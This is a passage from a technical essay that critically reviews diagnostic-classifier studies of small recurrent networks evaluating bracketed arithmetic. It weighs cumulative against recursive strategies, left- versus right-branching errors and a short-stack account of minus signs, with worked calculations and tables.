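If the operators are random and the current bracket is a right operand or lies inside one, s is equally likely to be +1 or -1, so positive and negative correlations cancel over many expressions. The remaining correlation comes from symbols where the current bracket is neither a right operand nor inside one, and at those symbols the two totals are equal. An expression that starts with d opening brackets has 1 + 4d such symbols, which in L9 is about a third of all symbols on average.

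The resulting correlation between the two targets is 0.36 to 0.38 on L9. A hidden state might also contain a trace of the latest numeral. That would help to predict the bracket subtotal, because the subtotal of a new bracket starts out equal to its first numeral. A linear classifier using both the running total and the latest numeral would reach 0.40 to 0.42.

The table compares the reported L9 scores with the scores that some simpler kinds of memory would produce. The comparison scores are calculated from the grammar, assuming random operators and uniformly drawn numerals. The lower end of each range assumes that all 1,430 bracketings are equally likely. The upper end assumes that every way of dividing the numerals between a bracket's two operands is equally likely.

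| Target | Reported score | If the hidden state held only | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.95 | the total of the bracket-ignoring rule | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Running total | 0.95 | the bracket subtotal | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Bracket subtotal | 0.52 | the running total | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Bracket subtotal | 0.52 | the running total and the latest numeral | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Mode | 93% | nothing (always predict plus) | 59 to 60% |
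| Mode | 93% | the latest operator | 66 to 68% |
| Mode | 93% | the recursive mode | 66 to 68% |

The scores for the running total and the mode are far above what a network that ignored brackets could produce. In expressions with nine numerals, ignoring the brackets gets so many signs wrong that the resulting total is only moderately related to the correct one. So the GRU must have used the brackets to set the signs, at least most of the time.

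Most of the 0.52, by contrast, can be explained without recursion. The remainder could come from partly computed bracket values, but traces of earlier numerals would also raise the score, and the published results cannot separate the two. A useful check would be to measure how well a linear model predicts the bracket subtotal from the input symbols alone. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a similar check on a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The Transformer had learned a calculation with powers, division and remainders, and linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities of the textbook formula well. Correlations with the raw input numbers explained only part of this success. For several of the quantities, probes on one part of the network already had substantial scores before the network was trained.

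### Predictions over the course of an expression

Veldhoen and colleagues also plotted the predictions symbol by symbol for two randomly picked L9 expressions, next to the target sequences. The first was ( ( ( -9 + 0 ) + ( 6 + ( -8 - 7 ) ) ) + ( ( -3 + -1 ) - ( 6 - -2 ) ) ), which equals -30. These are its target values after each numeral:

| Numeral | -9 | 0 | 6 | -8 | 7 | -3 | -1 | 6 | -2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
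| Running total | -9 | -9 | -3 | -11 | -18 | -21 | -22 | -28 | -30 |
| Bracket subtotal | -9 | -9 | 6 | -8 | -15 | -3 | -4 | 6 | 8 |

At the last numeral, the two targets are 38 apart. The running total then stays at -30, while the bracket subtotal moves to -12 and then -30 as the brackets close. The second expression was ( ( ( -6 + 10 ) - ( ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 6 ) - -6 ) ) - ( 10 - ( 8 + 5 ) ) ), which equals 9. The correlation between the two targets is about 0.29 in the first expression and -0.12 in the second, so both expressions help tell the strategies apart. In both plots, the predicted running total followed its target much more closely than the predicted bracket subtotal did.

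The predictions also differed from the targets in shape. The running total changes at only eight of the 33 symbols in the first expression and nine in the second, whereas the predicted values changed smoothly and at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network integrates information more gradually than the cumulative strategy does, and that the hypothesis needed refining.

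Gradual integration is plausible. An operator always comes between two numerals, and at least one closing bracket follows the last numeral of any expression longer than L1, so a network could spread each addition over two symbols and still have the right answer at the end.

The prediction's movement at every symbol could have a simpler cause than gradual integration. Each bracket and operator also changes the hidden state, and the classifier applies the same 15 weights throughout, so its prediction stays constant only if the changes in the 15 units cancel out in the weighted sum. A small error in the weights is enough to make the prediction drift during a run of brackets, even if the network has stored the total perfectly. If the network does integrate gradually, the prediction right after a numeral should tend to lie between the old total and the new one, then move closer to the new one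 at the next symbol. Two plots are too few to establish this pattern, and the papers report no measurement of it.

The comparison also depends on how the targets change from symbol to symbol. The bracket subtotal changes at 16 symbols in the first expression and 15 in the second, often by a large amount. For this reason alone, a slowly changing hidden state would match the running total better.

### Errors on the shortest expressions

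In the workshop paper, Veldhoen and colleagues also reported relatively high errors on short expressions, at L1 for the running total and at L2 for the mode. They took these errors as proof that the network deviates from the cumulative strategy "at least at some points". The journal version omits this remark and describes the mode as almost perfectly predictable up to L5, with accuracies of 0.98 to 1.0. The two descriptions of the mode are compatible if accuracy on L2 was about 0.98, since a 2 per cent error rate is high compared with none. The later publications do not discuss the error on L1.

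Neither error is evidence for the recursive strategy, since both strategies have the same values on L1 and L2. The error on L1 is still odd, because the running total there is just the one numeral, and the network's linear output unit learned to compute it from the same hidden state. If the network answers correctly, that state must encode the total linearly.

A likely explanation is that the classifier's weights are a compromise across every position in every expression, whereas the output unit only has to work after the last symbol. L1 is also unusual because every longer expression starts with an opening bracket. In L1 the network reads a numeral while still in its starting state, and the classifier may have had few such cases to learn from. Gradual integration would have a similar effect, because L1 has no later symbols during which the network could finish integrating the numeral.

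The error on L2 may come from the final closing bracket, where the mode returns to plus but no longer affects the answer. A network that left the mode at minus there would lose no accuracy. The mismatch would affect one symbol in five in L2 but only one in 33 in L9.

### How far the results extend

Hupkes and colleagues conclude that "the successful networks" follow a strategy very similar to the cumulative one. This claim is broader than the published comparison, which covers one GRU out of 20. The workshop paper mentions comparable results across training runs, except for the simple recurrent networks, but this refers to accuracy on the task, and equally accurate networks can have different hidden states. Hupkes later fitted diagnostic classifiers to LSTMs as well, but those results concern minus signs and their scope, not the running total or the bracket subtotal.

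In the dissertation, Hupkes also fitted a classifier to the best GRU's gates instead of its hidden state, and the classifier recovered the running total very poorly. This was expected, since the size of the total is of little use for deciding how much of each unit's old value to keep.

The papers do not report the number or lengths of the expressions used to fit the classifiers. Both would matter for the scores on L1, and for those on L8 and L9, which the GRU itself never saw in training. The code is public in a Python package called processing_arithmetics, and the workshop paper points to an older repository. There appears to be no published rerun of the comparison, either on more of the original GRUs or by another group. A rerun would need little computing power because the networks are small.

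Later studies have applied similar methods to larger models. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) tests whether language models add four numbers one at a time or add two pairs and then combine the results. Probes could read the sum of the last two numbers several layers before the sum of the last three, and the sum of all four later still. Adding in pairs never requires a sum of three numbers, so the paper concludes that the models add sequentially. The GRU experiment lacks this kind of evidence from the order of layers. However, the sums in the 2024 study had no brackets, so the models could add sequentially without working out any signs.

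*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports linear probes for a running total in a language model that carries a few vectors, called registers, from one chunk of text to the next. The R values were between 0.77 and 0.84, with all chunks of a problem kept on the same side of the train/test split. Unlike the GRU, that model writes its running totals in its text, and the probes' targets come from this text.

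Bracket values may be easier to find in problems where a running total would not work, such as those with multiplication or division. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) examines Transformers on problems that include division, such as ( x1 + x2 ) / x3. It tests whether problems with similar values of x1 + x2 have similar vectors at the plus sign. An arithmetic language with multiplication or division would be a harder test for the GRU.

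## Which expressions the networks get wrong

A network's mistakes also give evidence about its strategy, because two procedures that always give the same answers when run perfectly can fail on different expressions. Veldhoen and colleagues tested their best GRU separately on left-branching (L9L) and right-branching (L9R) expressions, and its squared errors were much larger on the right-branching ones.

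The two sets are alike in most other ways. Every expression has nine numerals, 33 symbols and eight nested brackets, and the answers are equally spread out. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference well either. The training set contained no expressions this long, and if its generator had no left-right bias, both shapes were equally rare at shorter lengths. If all bracketings were equally likely, the 3,000 expressions from L7 would include about 23 of each shape.

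Unlike the GRU, the TreeRNN had no more trouble with right-branching expressions than with left-branching ones. It had learned only to compare expressions, so Veldhoen and colleagues froze it and trained a network with one hidden layer to read the numerical answer from its final vector. The error was larger for deep trees, whichever way they branched. Small inaccuracies have more chances to build up in deep trees, because the innermost numerals in L9L and L9R pass through the combining function eight times, while no numeral passes through it more than four times in the most balanced expressions with nine numerals. A TreeRNN never has to store one operand while it reads the other, so the GRU's trouble with right-branching expressions seems to come from reading them left to right, not from their depth.

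According to Hupkes and colleagues, the diagnostic classifiers for the cumulative strategy showed the same asymmetry, doing excellently on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones. This is hardly independent evidence, because a network that ends with a wrong answer probably held a wrong total in its hidden state for some time before that, and a classifier judged against the correct total will then score poorly. The low scores on L9R could mean that the network kept no running total there, or that it kept one with some of the signs wrong. Scoring the classifier against the network's own answer at the last symbols would help to tell these apart, but the papers report no such comparison.

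### Ruling out the bracket-ignoring rule

Ignoring the brackets is the simplest procedure that does well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones. It gives each numeral the sign of the most recent operator, which is always correct on L9L. On L9R, it gives every numeral from the third onwards the wrong sign half the time, which would produce a mean squared error of about 513. A network that has learned nothing about structure could therefore do worse on right-branching expressions, as the GRU does, and only the size of the GRU's errors can rule out this explanation.

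L3 is a convenient place to check, because the training set contained no expressions of that length. The rule fails only on expressions of the form ( a - ( b ± c ) ), where it gives c the wrong sign and misses the answer by 2c. If both bracketings and both operators are equally likely and the numerals are drawn evenly from -10 to 10:

```
share of wrong answers     = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
mean squared size of 2c    = 4 × 36.7  ≈ 146.7
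mean squared error on L3   = 146.7 / 4 ≈ 36.7
```

Veldhoen and colleagues plotted the errors of their best networks on an axis that ends at 20. The GRU's error stays within that range at every length up to L9, so the GRU was not following this rule.

A network could, however, ignore the brackets and still achieve a lower squared error than the plain rule. When the first operator is a minus and the bracketing is unknown, the third numeral, c, is as likely to be added as subtracted, so the best guess leaves it out. This guess is off by c under either bracketing, whereas the plain rule is off by 2c under one and correct under the other. The mean squared error on L3 falls to 18.3, which would just fit on the axis. Longer expressions rule out this strategy too. If all bracketings are equally likely, the best guess from the numerals and operators alone has a mean squared error of about 44 on L4,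 74 on L5 and 209 on L9.

The GRU must therefore have used the brackets, which agrees with the decoding results for the mode. It may still have used them imperfectly, for instance by failing to track them through several nested minus signs. Such a weakness would be most visible in L9R.

### Consistent in 2016, inconsistent in 2018

The Amsterdam researchers interpreted the asymmetry in two opposite ways. In the workshop paper, Veldhoen and colleagues said the classifiers' lower accuracy on right-branching expressions was consistent with large stacks being hard to use, since left-branching expressions "can be processed strictly locally". They also wrote that left-branching expressions let the numbers accumulate directly.

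In the journal version, Hupkes and colleagues reversed this, calling the same result "inconsistent with the symbolic description of the cumulative strategy" because the strategy as written needs its stack for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones. They left the explanation to further research on which structures and operators are difficult for the network. Hupkes repeated the objection in the dissertation and used it to motivate a revised account of how the network handles minus signs. The conference abstract by Hupkes and colleagues concludes in favor of the cumulative strategy and omits the mismatch.

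The later papers are right about the procedure as written. If the difficulty came mainly from using the stack, L9L should be the harder set.

But the signs on a left-branching stack are all pluses, so a network could simply return to plus at each closing bracket. The sign identity implies that each numeral in a left-branching expression takes its sign only from the operator just before it. This is the local processing that the workshop paper refers to.

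In a right-branching expression, each numeral's sign depends on whether the number of minus signs before it is odd or even, so the ninth numeral's sign depends on all eight operators. The cumulative strategy tracks this with its mode alone, which must be reliable because nothing resets it before the last numeral. For example, ( 8 - ( 5 - ( 2 - 7 ) ) ) equals -2, but a procedure that misses the first minus gives 5, 2 and 7 the wrong signs and gets 18. In the left-branching ( ( ( 8 - 5 ) - 2 ) - 7 ), which equals -6, the same error affects only the sign of the 5, and the result is 4.

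The workshop paper was therefore right that left-branching expressions are local, but large stacks are a poor explanation for trouble with right-branching ones, at least under the cumulative strategy. The later objection correctly describes when the written procedure uses its stack, but it applies to the strategy itself only if the difficulty comes from retrieving stored signs.

### What has to be noisy

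A procedure that runs exactly makes no errors, so predicting which expressions are hard requires an assumption about what goes wrong. The predictions depend heavily on that assumption.

Suppose that a network reads an operator as its opposite with a small probability p. Each wrong sign adds about 147 to the expected squared error, as in the calculation for L3, so it is enough to count wrong signs. In L9L each of the eight operators can spoil one numeral. In L9R a numeral has the wrong sign if the network has misread an odd number of the operators before it:

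```
expected number of wrong signs

L9L:   8p
L9R:   sum over j = 1 to 8 of  ( 1 - (1 - 2p)^j ) / 2
       ≈ 36p  when p is small
```

If a network misreads one operator in 100, its mean squared error is about 12 on L9L and 50 on L9R. These figures are the same for the cumulative and recursive strategies, because misreading an operator amounts to evaluating a different expression correctly.

The table gives the mean squared errors for this and several other faults, each occurring independently in 1% of cases. The figures come from calculations on the two procedures, not from any network, and assume random operators and numerals drawn with equal probability.

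| Fault | Strategy | L9L | L9R |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator is read as its opposite | Both | 12 | 50 |
| A stored sign comes back reversed | Cumulative | 10 | 0 |
| A stored sign comes back reversed | Recursive | 61 | 61 |
| A stored sign is lost and replaced by plus | Cumulative | 0 | 0 |
| A stored sign is lost and replaced by plus | Recursive | 0 | 25 |
| A stored number is lost and replaced by zero | Recursive | 0 | 3 |

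Left-branching expressions are harder than right-branching ones only for a cumulative strategy that retrieves its stored signs reversed. The 2018 objection tacitly assumes this case. If a lost sign defaults to plus, the two kinds of expression are equally hard. If the errors occur at the operators themselves, right-branching expressions are harder, as they were for the GRU.

The asymmetry does not favor the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, though, because a network using the recursive strategy could also fail more often on L9R. The recursive strategy's result stack contains only zeros in a left-branching expression, but comes to hold the first seven numerals in a right-branching one. A network that sometimes forgets stored numbers, or lets them shrink towards zero, would therefore lose nothing on left-branching expressions and a good deal on right-branching ones.

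This argument also depends on the kind of noise. If every stored number, including the zeros, picked up random noise of the same size, the two shapes would be equally hard, because they are mirror images and keep numbers on the stack for the same total time. Forgetting seems more natural for a small network, since a plain zero may need no storage at all, but that is a guess about how the network would encode zero.

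### Right-branching expressions with only plus signs

The two strategies require different work on expressions like ( 3 + ( 1 + ( -2 + ( 4 + 3 ) ) ) ), which are fully right-branching but contain no minus operator. Under the cumulative strategy, the mode stays at plus throughout and the network only has to add the numerals as they arrive, just as in a left-branching expression. Under the recursive strategy, the network still has to store 3, 1 and -2 and add them after the brackets close.

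If the GRU has little trouble with long right-branching expressions that contain only plus signs, the difficulty of L9R must come from handling the signs, not from storing numbers. A recursive network could produce the same result only if it stored numbers well and signs badly, which would be odd because signs are easier to store. If the all-plus expressions are about as hard as other right-branching ones, that would be evidence against the running total as an explanation. The test assumes that the network rarely mistakes a plus for a minus, because that mistake would hurt both strategies equally.

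The test would be more informative if minus signs replaced plus signs one at a time, with the numerals and brackets unchanged. If signs are the problem, errors should increase with each replacement, and missing an early minus should cause a larger error than missing a late one. If storing numbers is the problem, the error should be high before any signs are changed and should vary less as minuses are added.

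The right baseline for right-branching expressions with only plus signs is left-branching expressions with only plus signs, rather than perfect performance. A running total may lose a little of its value at each symbol, and most numerals in a right-branching expression arrive earlier, so the network has to retain them for longer. If the total lost one per cent of its value at every symbol, the mean squared error would be about 6 on L9L and 11 on L9R, whatever the operators. A small difference between the two all-plus sets would therefore not be evidence against the cumulative strategy.

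Hupkes works through the expression above as an illustration, but the publications do not report the networks' errors on this class. Those errors cannot be inferred from the existing L9R results. With random operators, only one in 256 right-branching expressions with nine numerals has no minus operator, so the class has almost no effect on the average. Measuring the errors would require generating these expressions separately, which is easy, but not retraining the networks.

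### Paperno's left-branching and right-branching phrases

The same asymmetry occurs in a task with no numbers to add. Paperno (2022), in *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, trained networks to work out whom a phrase refers to in a small imaginary world with four people (Ann, Bill, Garry and Donna) and four relations (child, parent, friend and enemy). Everyone has exactly one of each relation, assigned at random for each run. Paperno wrote the same chains of relations in two languages, a left-branching one with phrases such as "Ann's child's friend" and a right-branching one with phrases such as "the friend of the child of Ann". Each network learned only one of these languages.

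The networks were simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 hidden units, compared with 15 in the arithmetic experiments. Paperno measured the length of a phrase by its content words, so "Ann's child's friend" has three. For each maximum length from three to seven, the training set included all the shorter phrases and 80 per cent of the phrases of that length, and the test used only phrases of that length left out of training. Training started with single names and added the next length after every ten passes through the data. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over ten runs. Guessing among the four people would give 25 per cent.

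| Content words | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, left-branching | 98 | 95 | 100 | 92 | 94 |
| GRU, right-branching | 17 | 42 | 21 | 37 | 25 |
| LSTM, left-branching | 90 | 90 | 76 | 93 | 90 |
| LSTM, right-branching | 2 | 29 | 12 | 23 | 10 |

Both gated networks learned to apply relations in the order they read them, but not in the opposite order. Their solution for left-branching phrases also worked on longer ones. After training on phrases of up to three content words, GRUs were right on 96 per cent of phrases with seven, and LSTMs on 77 per cent. Success depended on introducing longer phrases gradually during training. When the networks saw all lengths from the beginning, average accuracy on left-branching phrases dropped to between 25 and 34 per cent.

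Paperno found that the networks tended to ignore everything except the end of right-branching phrases, giving the same answer for "the enemy of Ann", "the friend of the enemy of Ann" and "the child of the enemy of Ann". This may explain why some scores are far below chance. If nobody is their own friend, enemy, parent or child, adding one relation always changes the answer, so a network that skips it is always wrong on phrases with three content words. With four, a network that skips two relations can still be right, because the friend of Ann's friend is Ann, and accuracy is higher on those phrases.

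Paperno explains the asymmetry by what a network has to remember. In "Ann's child's friend", the phrase so far always refers to one person, so four states are enough. After "the friend of the child of", the network does not yet know the person, so it has to remember a function to apply to whichever name comes next. Each relation in these worlds maps the people one to one, so chains of relations can produce at most 24 of the 4^4 = 256 functions from four people to four people. Since 24 functions are not many for a network with 256 units, the failure looks more like a failure to learn than a lack of capacity.

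The arithmetic task has a counterpart to this function. The beginning of a right-branching sum determines what to do with the next value, x. After ( 8 - ( 5 - ( 2 -, for example, the function is 5 - x. However long the beginning is, the function is always a total plus x or a total minus x, so a running total and a sign describe it completely. This may be why the GRU had any success with right-branching sums. Paperno likewise suggests that recurrent networks can process more than left-branching structures when the language permits a shortcut like the cumulative strategy.

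Paperno also takes the GRU's high error on right-branching sums as a sign that it had memorised a few small stacks and could not handle new ones. That does not follow if the GRU used the cumulative strategy as written, because that strategy never needs a stored sign in these expressions. Memorised stacks would better explain the errors of a network that stores numbers. The training also differed: Paperno's networks were trained on phrases that branched in only one direction, so they never had to distinguish between structures, whereas the arithmetic GRU was trained on left-branching, right-branching and mixed expressions together.

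## How the networks keep track of minus signs

The cumulative mode, which is the sign the next numeral should get, can be read quite accurately from the best GRU's hidden state, but this does not explain how the network works out the sign. The cumulative strategy, as written, uses a stack to do this, and it relies on the stack most in left-branching expressions, where the GRU's errors were smaller. In the dissertation, Hupkes therefore proposed a different way of storing signs and tested it with new diagnostic classifiers.

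Some of this work probably goes back to a 2017 paper by Hupkes and Zuidema, *Diagnostic classification and symbolic guidance to understand and improve recurrent neural networks*. It appeared at a NIPS workshop on interpreting and visualising deep learning, according to the publications list of the ILLC, the researchers' institute in Amsterdam. In the conference abstract, Hupkes and colleagues refer readers to the 2017 paper for a more detailed analysis that includes the gates.

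### A full stack and a short stack

Hupkes calls the full stack, which stores the mode at every opening bracket, "elegant for its simplicity" but inconsistent with how easy left-branching expressions are. The alternative is to start using the stack only once a bracket follows a minus sign. Until then, every bracket opens in plus mode, so the network has no sign to remember and can return to plus mode whenever a bracket closes.

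Hupkes presents the alternative in words and drawings. Written out as a procedure, it could look like this:

```
start     result = 0, mode = +, stack empty
(         if the stack is empty and mode is +, store nothing;
          otherwise push mode
numeral   add it to result if mode is +, subtract it if mode is -
+         no change
-         reverse mode
)         if the stack is empty, set mode = +;
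          otherwise pop mode
```

The short stack always gives the same mode as the full stack, because it leaves out only the entries below the first minus, which are all pluses. If the procedure stored nothing for a bracket, the short stack is empty again when that bracket closes, because all the brackets inside it have already closed. The mode then becomes plus, the sign the bracket opened with.

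Once the short stack contains a minus, the procedure stores a sign at every later opening bracket, even one that follows a plus. Hupkes's drawings show this too, although they store the operator before each bracket rather than the mode. In ( 3 + ( 4 - ( 5 + ( 1 + -3 ) ) ) ), the short stack grows to two signs and the full stack to four.

The next table shows both versions applied to ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) and ( 8 + ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), which differ only in the first operator.

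| Symbol | Mode, 8 - ... | Full stack | Short stack | Mode, 8 + ... | Full stack | Short stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | + | + | empty | + | + | empty |
| 8 | + | + | empty | + | + | empty |
| - or + | - | + | empty | + | + | empty |
| ( | - | +, - | - | + | +, + | empty |
| ( | - | +, -, - | -, - | + | +, +, + | empty |
| 5 | - | +, -, - | -, - | + | +, +, + | empty |
| - | + | +, -, - | -, - | - | +, +, + | empty |
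| 7 | + | +, -, - | -, - | - | +, +, + | empty |
| ) | - | +, - | - | + | +, + | empty |
| - | + | +, - | - | - | +, + | empty |
| 2 | + | +, - | - | - | +, + | empty |
| ) | - | + | empty | + | + | empty |
| ) | + | empty | empty | + | empty | empty |

In the first expression, the network must still have the first minus stored when ( 5 - 7 ) closes. If it returns to plus, it subtracts the 2 and gets 8 instead of 12. In the second expression, it can return to plus without storing any sign, so the short stack stays empty throughout.

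The short stack also stays empty in every left-branching expression, because no bracket in these expressions follows an operator. The full stack, by contrast, holds an average of 4.4 signs over the 33 symbols of an L9L expression. This makes the short stack a good explanation for the GRU's success on left-branching expressions.

It does less to explain why right-branching expressions are hard. With random operators, the short stack holds 2.7 signs on average in L9R, compared with 4.4 for the full stack, but the stored signs never affect the answer in these expressions. Storing them might still disturb the running total or the mode, since they all share the same 15 units, but the dissertation does not test this.

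### Two variables for minus scopes

To use the short stack, a network has to track whether it is inside a minus scope, the part of an expression inside a bracket that follows a minus sign. Hupkes defined two target variables for this. The first, here called the scope flag, is 1 inside at least one minus scope and 0 elsewhere. The second, the bracket count, is the number of closing brackets needed to leave the outermost minus scope. It is 0 outside any minus scope, becomes 1 when the outermost scope opens, and then goes up with each opening bracket and down with each closing one.

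Hupkes traces the variables through a nine-numeral expression that equals -10. The first column of the table, read from top to bottom, gives the whole expression. Each row groups neighbouring symbols with the same flag and count, and the second column gives the mode after each symbol.

| Symbols | Mode | Scope flag | Bracket count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ( -2 - | + + + - | 0 | 0 |
| ( 6 - | - - + | 1 | 1 |
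| ( | + | 1 | 2 |
| ( 8 + | + + + | 1 | 3 |
| ( -3 - 10 | + + - - | 1 | 4 |
| ) | + | 1 | 3 |
| ) - | + - | 1 | 2 |
| ( -2 - 10 | - - + + | 1 | 3 |
| ) | - | 1 | 2 |
| ) | + | 1 | 1 |
| ) ) - | - + - | 0 | 0 |
| ( 1 - -8 | - - + + | 1 | 1 |
| ) ) | - + | 0 | 0 |

The count covers only brackets that are already open. When the first scope opens, the count is 1, although five closing brackets come before the scope ends, because four more brackets open inside it. (Hupkes's caption has the count switch to 1 at the first minus sign, but in the printed values it switches at the bracket after it. The flag shown here follows the printed count.)

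In the procedure above, the flag shows whether the short stack contains anything, and the count is the number of signs on it. Sometimes a network also needs the signs themselves, which neither variable gives. For example, ( 8 - ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 1 ) - 7 ) ) ) equals -3 and ( 8 - ( 5 + ( ( 2 - 1 ) - 7 ) ) ) equals 9. After ( 2 - 1 ) closes, the flag is 1 and the count is 2 in both expressions, but the network must subtract the 7 in the first and add it in the second, because the 7 lies inside two minus scopes in the first and only one in the second.

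Hupkes also fitted classifiers to deeper levels, such as whether the current position is inside at least two minus scopes. She reports in the dissertation that the hidden states contain this information too, but does not plot the results. The information matters for the short-stack account because a network without it would get the sign wrong in one of these two expressions.

### Results for GRUs and LSTMs

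Hupkes fitted classifiers for the flag and the count to the hidden states of both GRUs and LSTMs, and plotted the average and best accuracy of each type from L1 to L9 on axes running from 90 to 100 per cent. Hupkes reports that "virtually all networks" represent the flag and that the error on the count is very low. This evidence is broader than the comparison of the running total with the bracket subtotal, which covers a single GRU.

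High accuracy means little on the shortest expressions, L1 and L2, because they contain no minus scopes and "outside" is always correct. The next table shows how accurate always answering "outside" would be on longer expressions. The figures are calculated from the grammar with random operators, and the ranges cover the same two assumptions about bracketings as before.

| Length | Symbols inside a minus scope | Accuracy of always answering "outside" |
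|---|---|---|
| L3 | 11% | 89% |
| L5 | 25 to 27% | 73 to 75% |
| L7 | 34 to 38% | 62 to 66% |
| L9 | 40 to 45% | 55 to 60% |

An accuracy above 90 per cent is therefore only slightly better than this baseline on L3, but far better on L9. The count has the same baseline, because always predicting 0 is correct exactly when the network is outside every scope.

Hupkes labels both scores "binary accuracy", which is an odd term for a count that can reach 7. Keras, the software library used to build the networks, at the time calculated binary accuracy by rounding each prediction and checking whether it equalled the target. If Hupkes used that measure, a high score means the classifier usually recovered the exact number of brackets, which is much harder than recovering the flag.

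### One unit is enough to read the flag

Hupkes then looked at where the best GRU and the best LSTM encode the flag. In both networks, the classifier gave large weights to several of the 15 units, so the information seemed to be spread out. To check this, Hupkes kept the classifier's weight for one unit at a time, set the others to zero, and measured the accuracy again. In each network, one unit alone predicted the flag almost perfectly.

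The plots of these results show two baselines, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer and that of always giving the rarer one. These add up to 100 per cent. Both appear on an axis that starts at about 40 per cent, so the higher baseline can hardly be much above 60 per cent. The single units are far more accurate than that.

This also shows why a classifier's weights are a poor guide to where a network encodes a variable. The weights depend on the scale of the activations and on how the units are correlated. When the classifier can read a yes-or-no variable almost perfectly, training it further tends to increase its weights, because larger weights make its correct predictions more confident.

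The masking experiment is stronger evidence that one unit is sufficient than that the others carry no information. Hupkes did not refit the remaining weight, so a useful unit can fail because the threshold is wrong for it. Suppose a unit has weight 4 and the classifier's constant is -5. The activation h never exceeds 1, so if the constant stays in place, 4h - 5 is always negative and the classifier always outputs "outside", even if h tracks the flag perfectly. Fitting a new classifier to each unit would avoid this problem.

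Hupkes suggests that the other large weights might be traces of earlier solutions from training, a form of robustness, or a result of different functions in the network being related, but does not decide between these explanations. The finding fits the earlier visual impression that one unit of the best GRU, the tenth, might mark the scope of a minus sign. Decoding cannot show whether the network uses the unit that predicts the flag.

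### What the gates encode

Hupkes also fitted classifiers to the update and reset gates of the best GRU to predict the flag, the count, the mode, whether the mode should switch, and the running total. The classifiers predicted the flag and the count much better than the mode. Hupkes took this as support for the short stack, since a network could use the flag and the count as intermediate steps in computing the mode.

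However, the flag and the count may be easier to read from the gates than the mode is. A GRU computes its gates from the current symbol and the previous hidden state, so a variable that rarely changes is easy to predict from the gates. In the nine-numeral example above, the flag changes at four of the 33 symbols and the mode at 14. A minus sign also reverses the mode, so the new mode depends on both the old mode and the symbol together, which is harder for a linear classifier to recover. A network with a full stack could show the same difference.

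A single hidden unit predicted the flag with high accuracy, but no single gate value did. Hupkes's explanation is that a hidden unit can influence every gate at the next step, so one unit is enough to make the flag available everywhere. Each gate value, however, controls only one hidden unit, so information that affects many units has to appear in many gate values.

The update gate did better than the reset gate on all five targets, and Hupkes does not explain why. One reason may be that some reset gates vary little. In a separate analysis, Hupkes counted how often each gate value was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and found that several reset gates were below 0.1 much of the time. A gate that is nearly always closed cannot carry much information about the expression. But this can only be part of the explanation, since many update gates were also near one of the extremes some of the time.

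### How strongly the results favor the short stack

Hupkes concludes that the networks approximate the cumulative strategy with a shortcut that "only employs a stack when a minus occurs in the expression". More precisely, the minus has to come before a bracket. Hupkes proposed the shortcut after finding that the original account did not fit, but then tested it on variables that the first analysis had not included. The classifiers could have failed on these variables. Still, the test was not fully independent, because the networks were the same and plots of individual units had already shown signs of minus scopes.

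A bigger problem is that a full stack contains the same information, since a network is inside a minus scope exactly when its stack contains at least one minus. If each position on the stack had its own unit, with 1 for a minus and 0 for a plus or an empty position, a linear classifier could read the flag by checking whether the units summed to more than 0. Both accounts therefore predict high accuracy on the flag.

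The count is more informative. On a full stack, it is the number of entries from the lowest minus upwards, which a weighted sum of the separate signs does not generally give. The single units that predict the flag are also evidence for the short stack, because a network that stored every sign would have no obvious need for a unit that combines them into one yes-or-no value. But this evidence is indirect, and the masking results cover only two networks.

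A more direct test, which the dissertation does not report, would use the symbols outside all minus scopes. At these symbols, a full stack contains one plus for each open bracket, while the short stack is empty. If the network uses a full stack, a classifier should therefore be able to recover the number of open brackets. If the classifier fails, the short stack becomes more plausible, although a full stack could represent each plus by zero activation, which would make the two accounts practically the same.

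The GRU also differs from the cumulative strategy in that its decoded running total changes gradually and at every symbol. The short stack does not explain this mismatch either, because it changes only how the network stores signs. Both versions of the procedure still add or subtract each numeral in a single step.

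## What better decoding does and does not show

Hupkes and colleagues inferred the GRU's strategy from the scores of the diagnostic classifiers, which recovered the running total far better than the bracket subtotal. Their inference has three premises:

1. If a network computes a variable or keeps track of it, a classifier should be able to extract the variable from the hidden states.
2. If a classifier predicts the variable with high accuracy, this indicates that the network computes it.
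3. If the accuracy is low, this suggests that the hidden states do not represent the variable.

Given these premises, the high score for the running total is evidence that the GRU computes it, and the low score for the bracket subtotal is evidence that the GRU works without it.

### What one strategy's memory implies about the other

The two strategies look like equal rivals, each with its own number for a classifier to find. But the memory of the recursive strategy also determines the running total. After ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3, the bracket subtotal is -1, the stored results are 0, 5 and 0, and the stored signs are plus, minus and plus. Closing the three open brackets at once gives the running total of 6:

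```
innermost bracket    0 + (-1) = -1
middle bracket       5 - (-1) =  6
outermost bracket    0 + 6    =  6
```

This works after every symbol, because closing the brackets early does not change the sign of any numeral so far.

The variables tracked by the cumulative strategy do not determine the subtotal of the current bracket. After both `( 5 + ( 1` and `( 4 + ( 2`, the running total is 6, the mode is plus and the mode stack holds two pluses, but the bracket subtotal is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A network with the cumulative strategy does not need to distinguish the two cases, since any given continuation leads to the same answer in both.

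A network using either the cumulative or the recursive strategy could have hidden states that contain enough information to work out the running total, so the case against recursion depends on the poor decoding of the bracket subtotal.

The good decoding of the running total still counts for something, because the classifiers were linear. Suppose that after ( a ± ( b a network stores the outer value a, the sign s and the bracket subtotal b in separate units. A linear classifier has to give b the same weight whether s is plus or minus. If both signs are equally common, the best weight for b is zero:

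```
running total           = a + s × b
best linear prediction  = a
correlation             = sqrt( 1/2 ) ≈ 0.71
```

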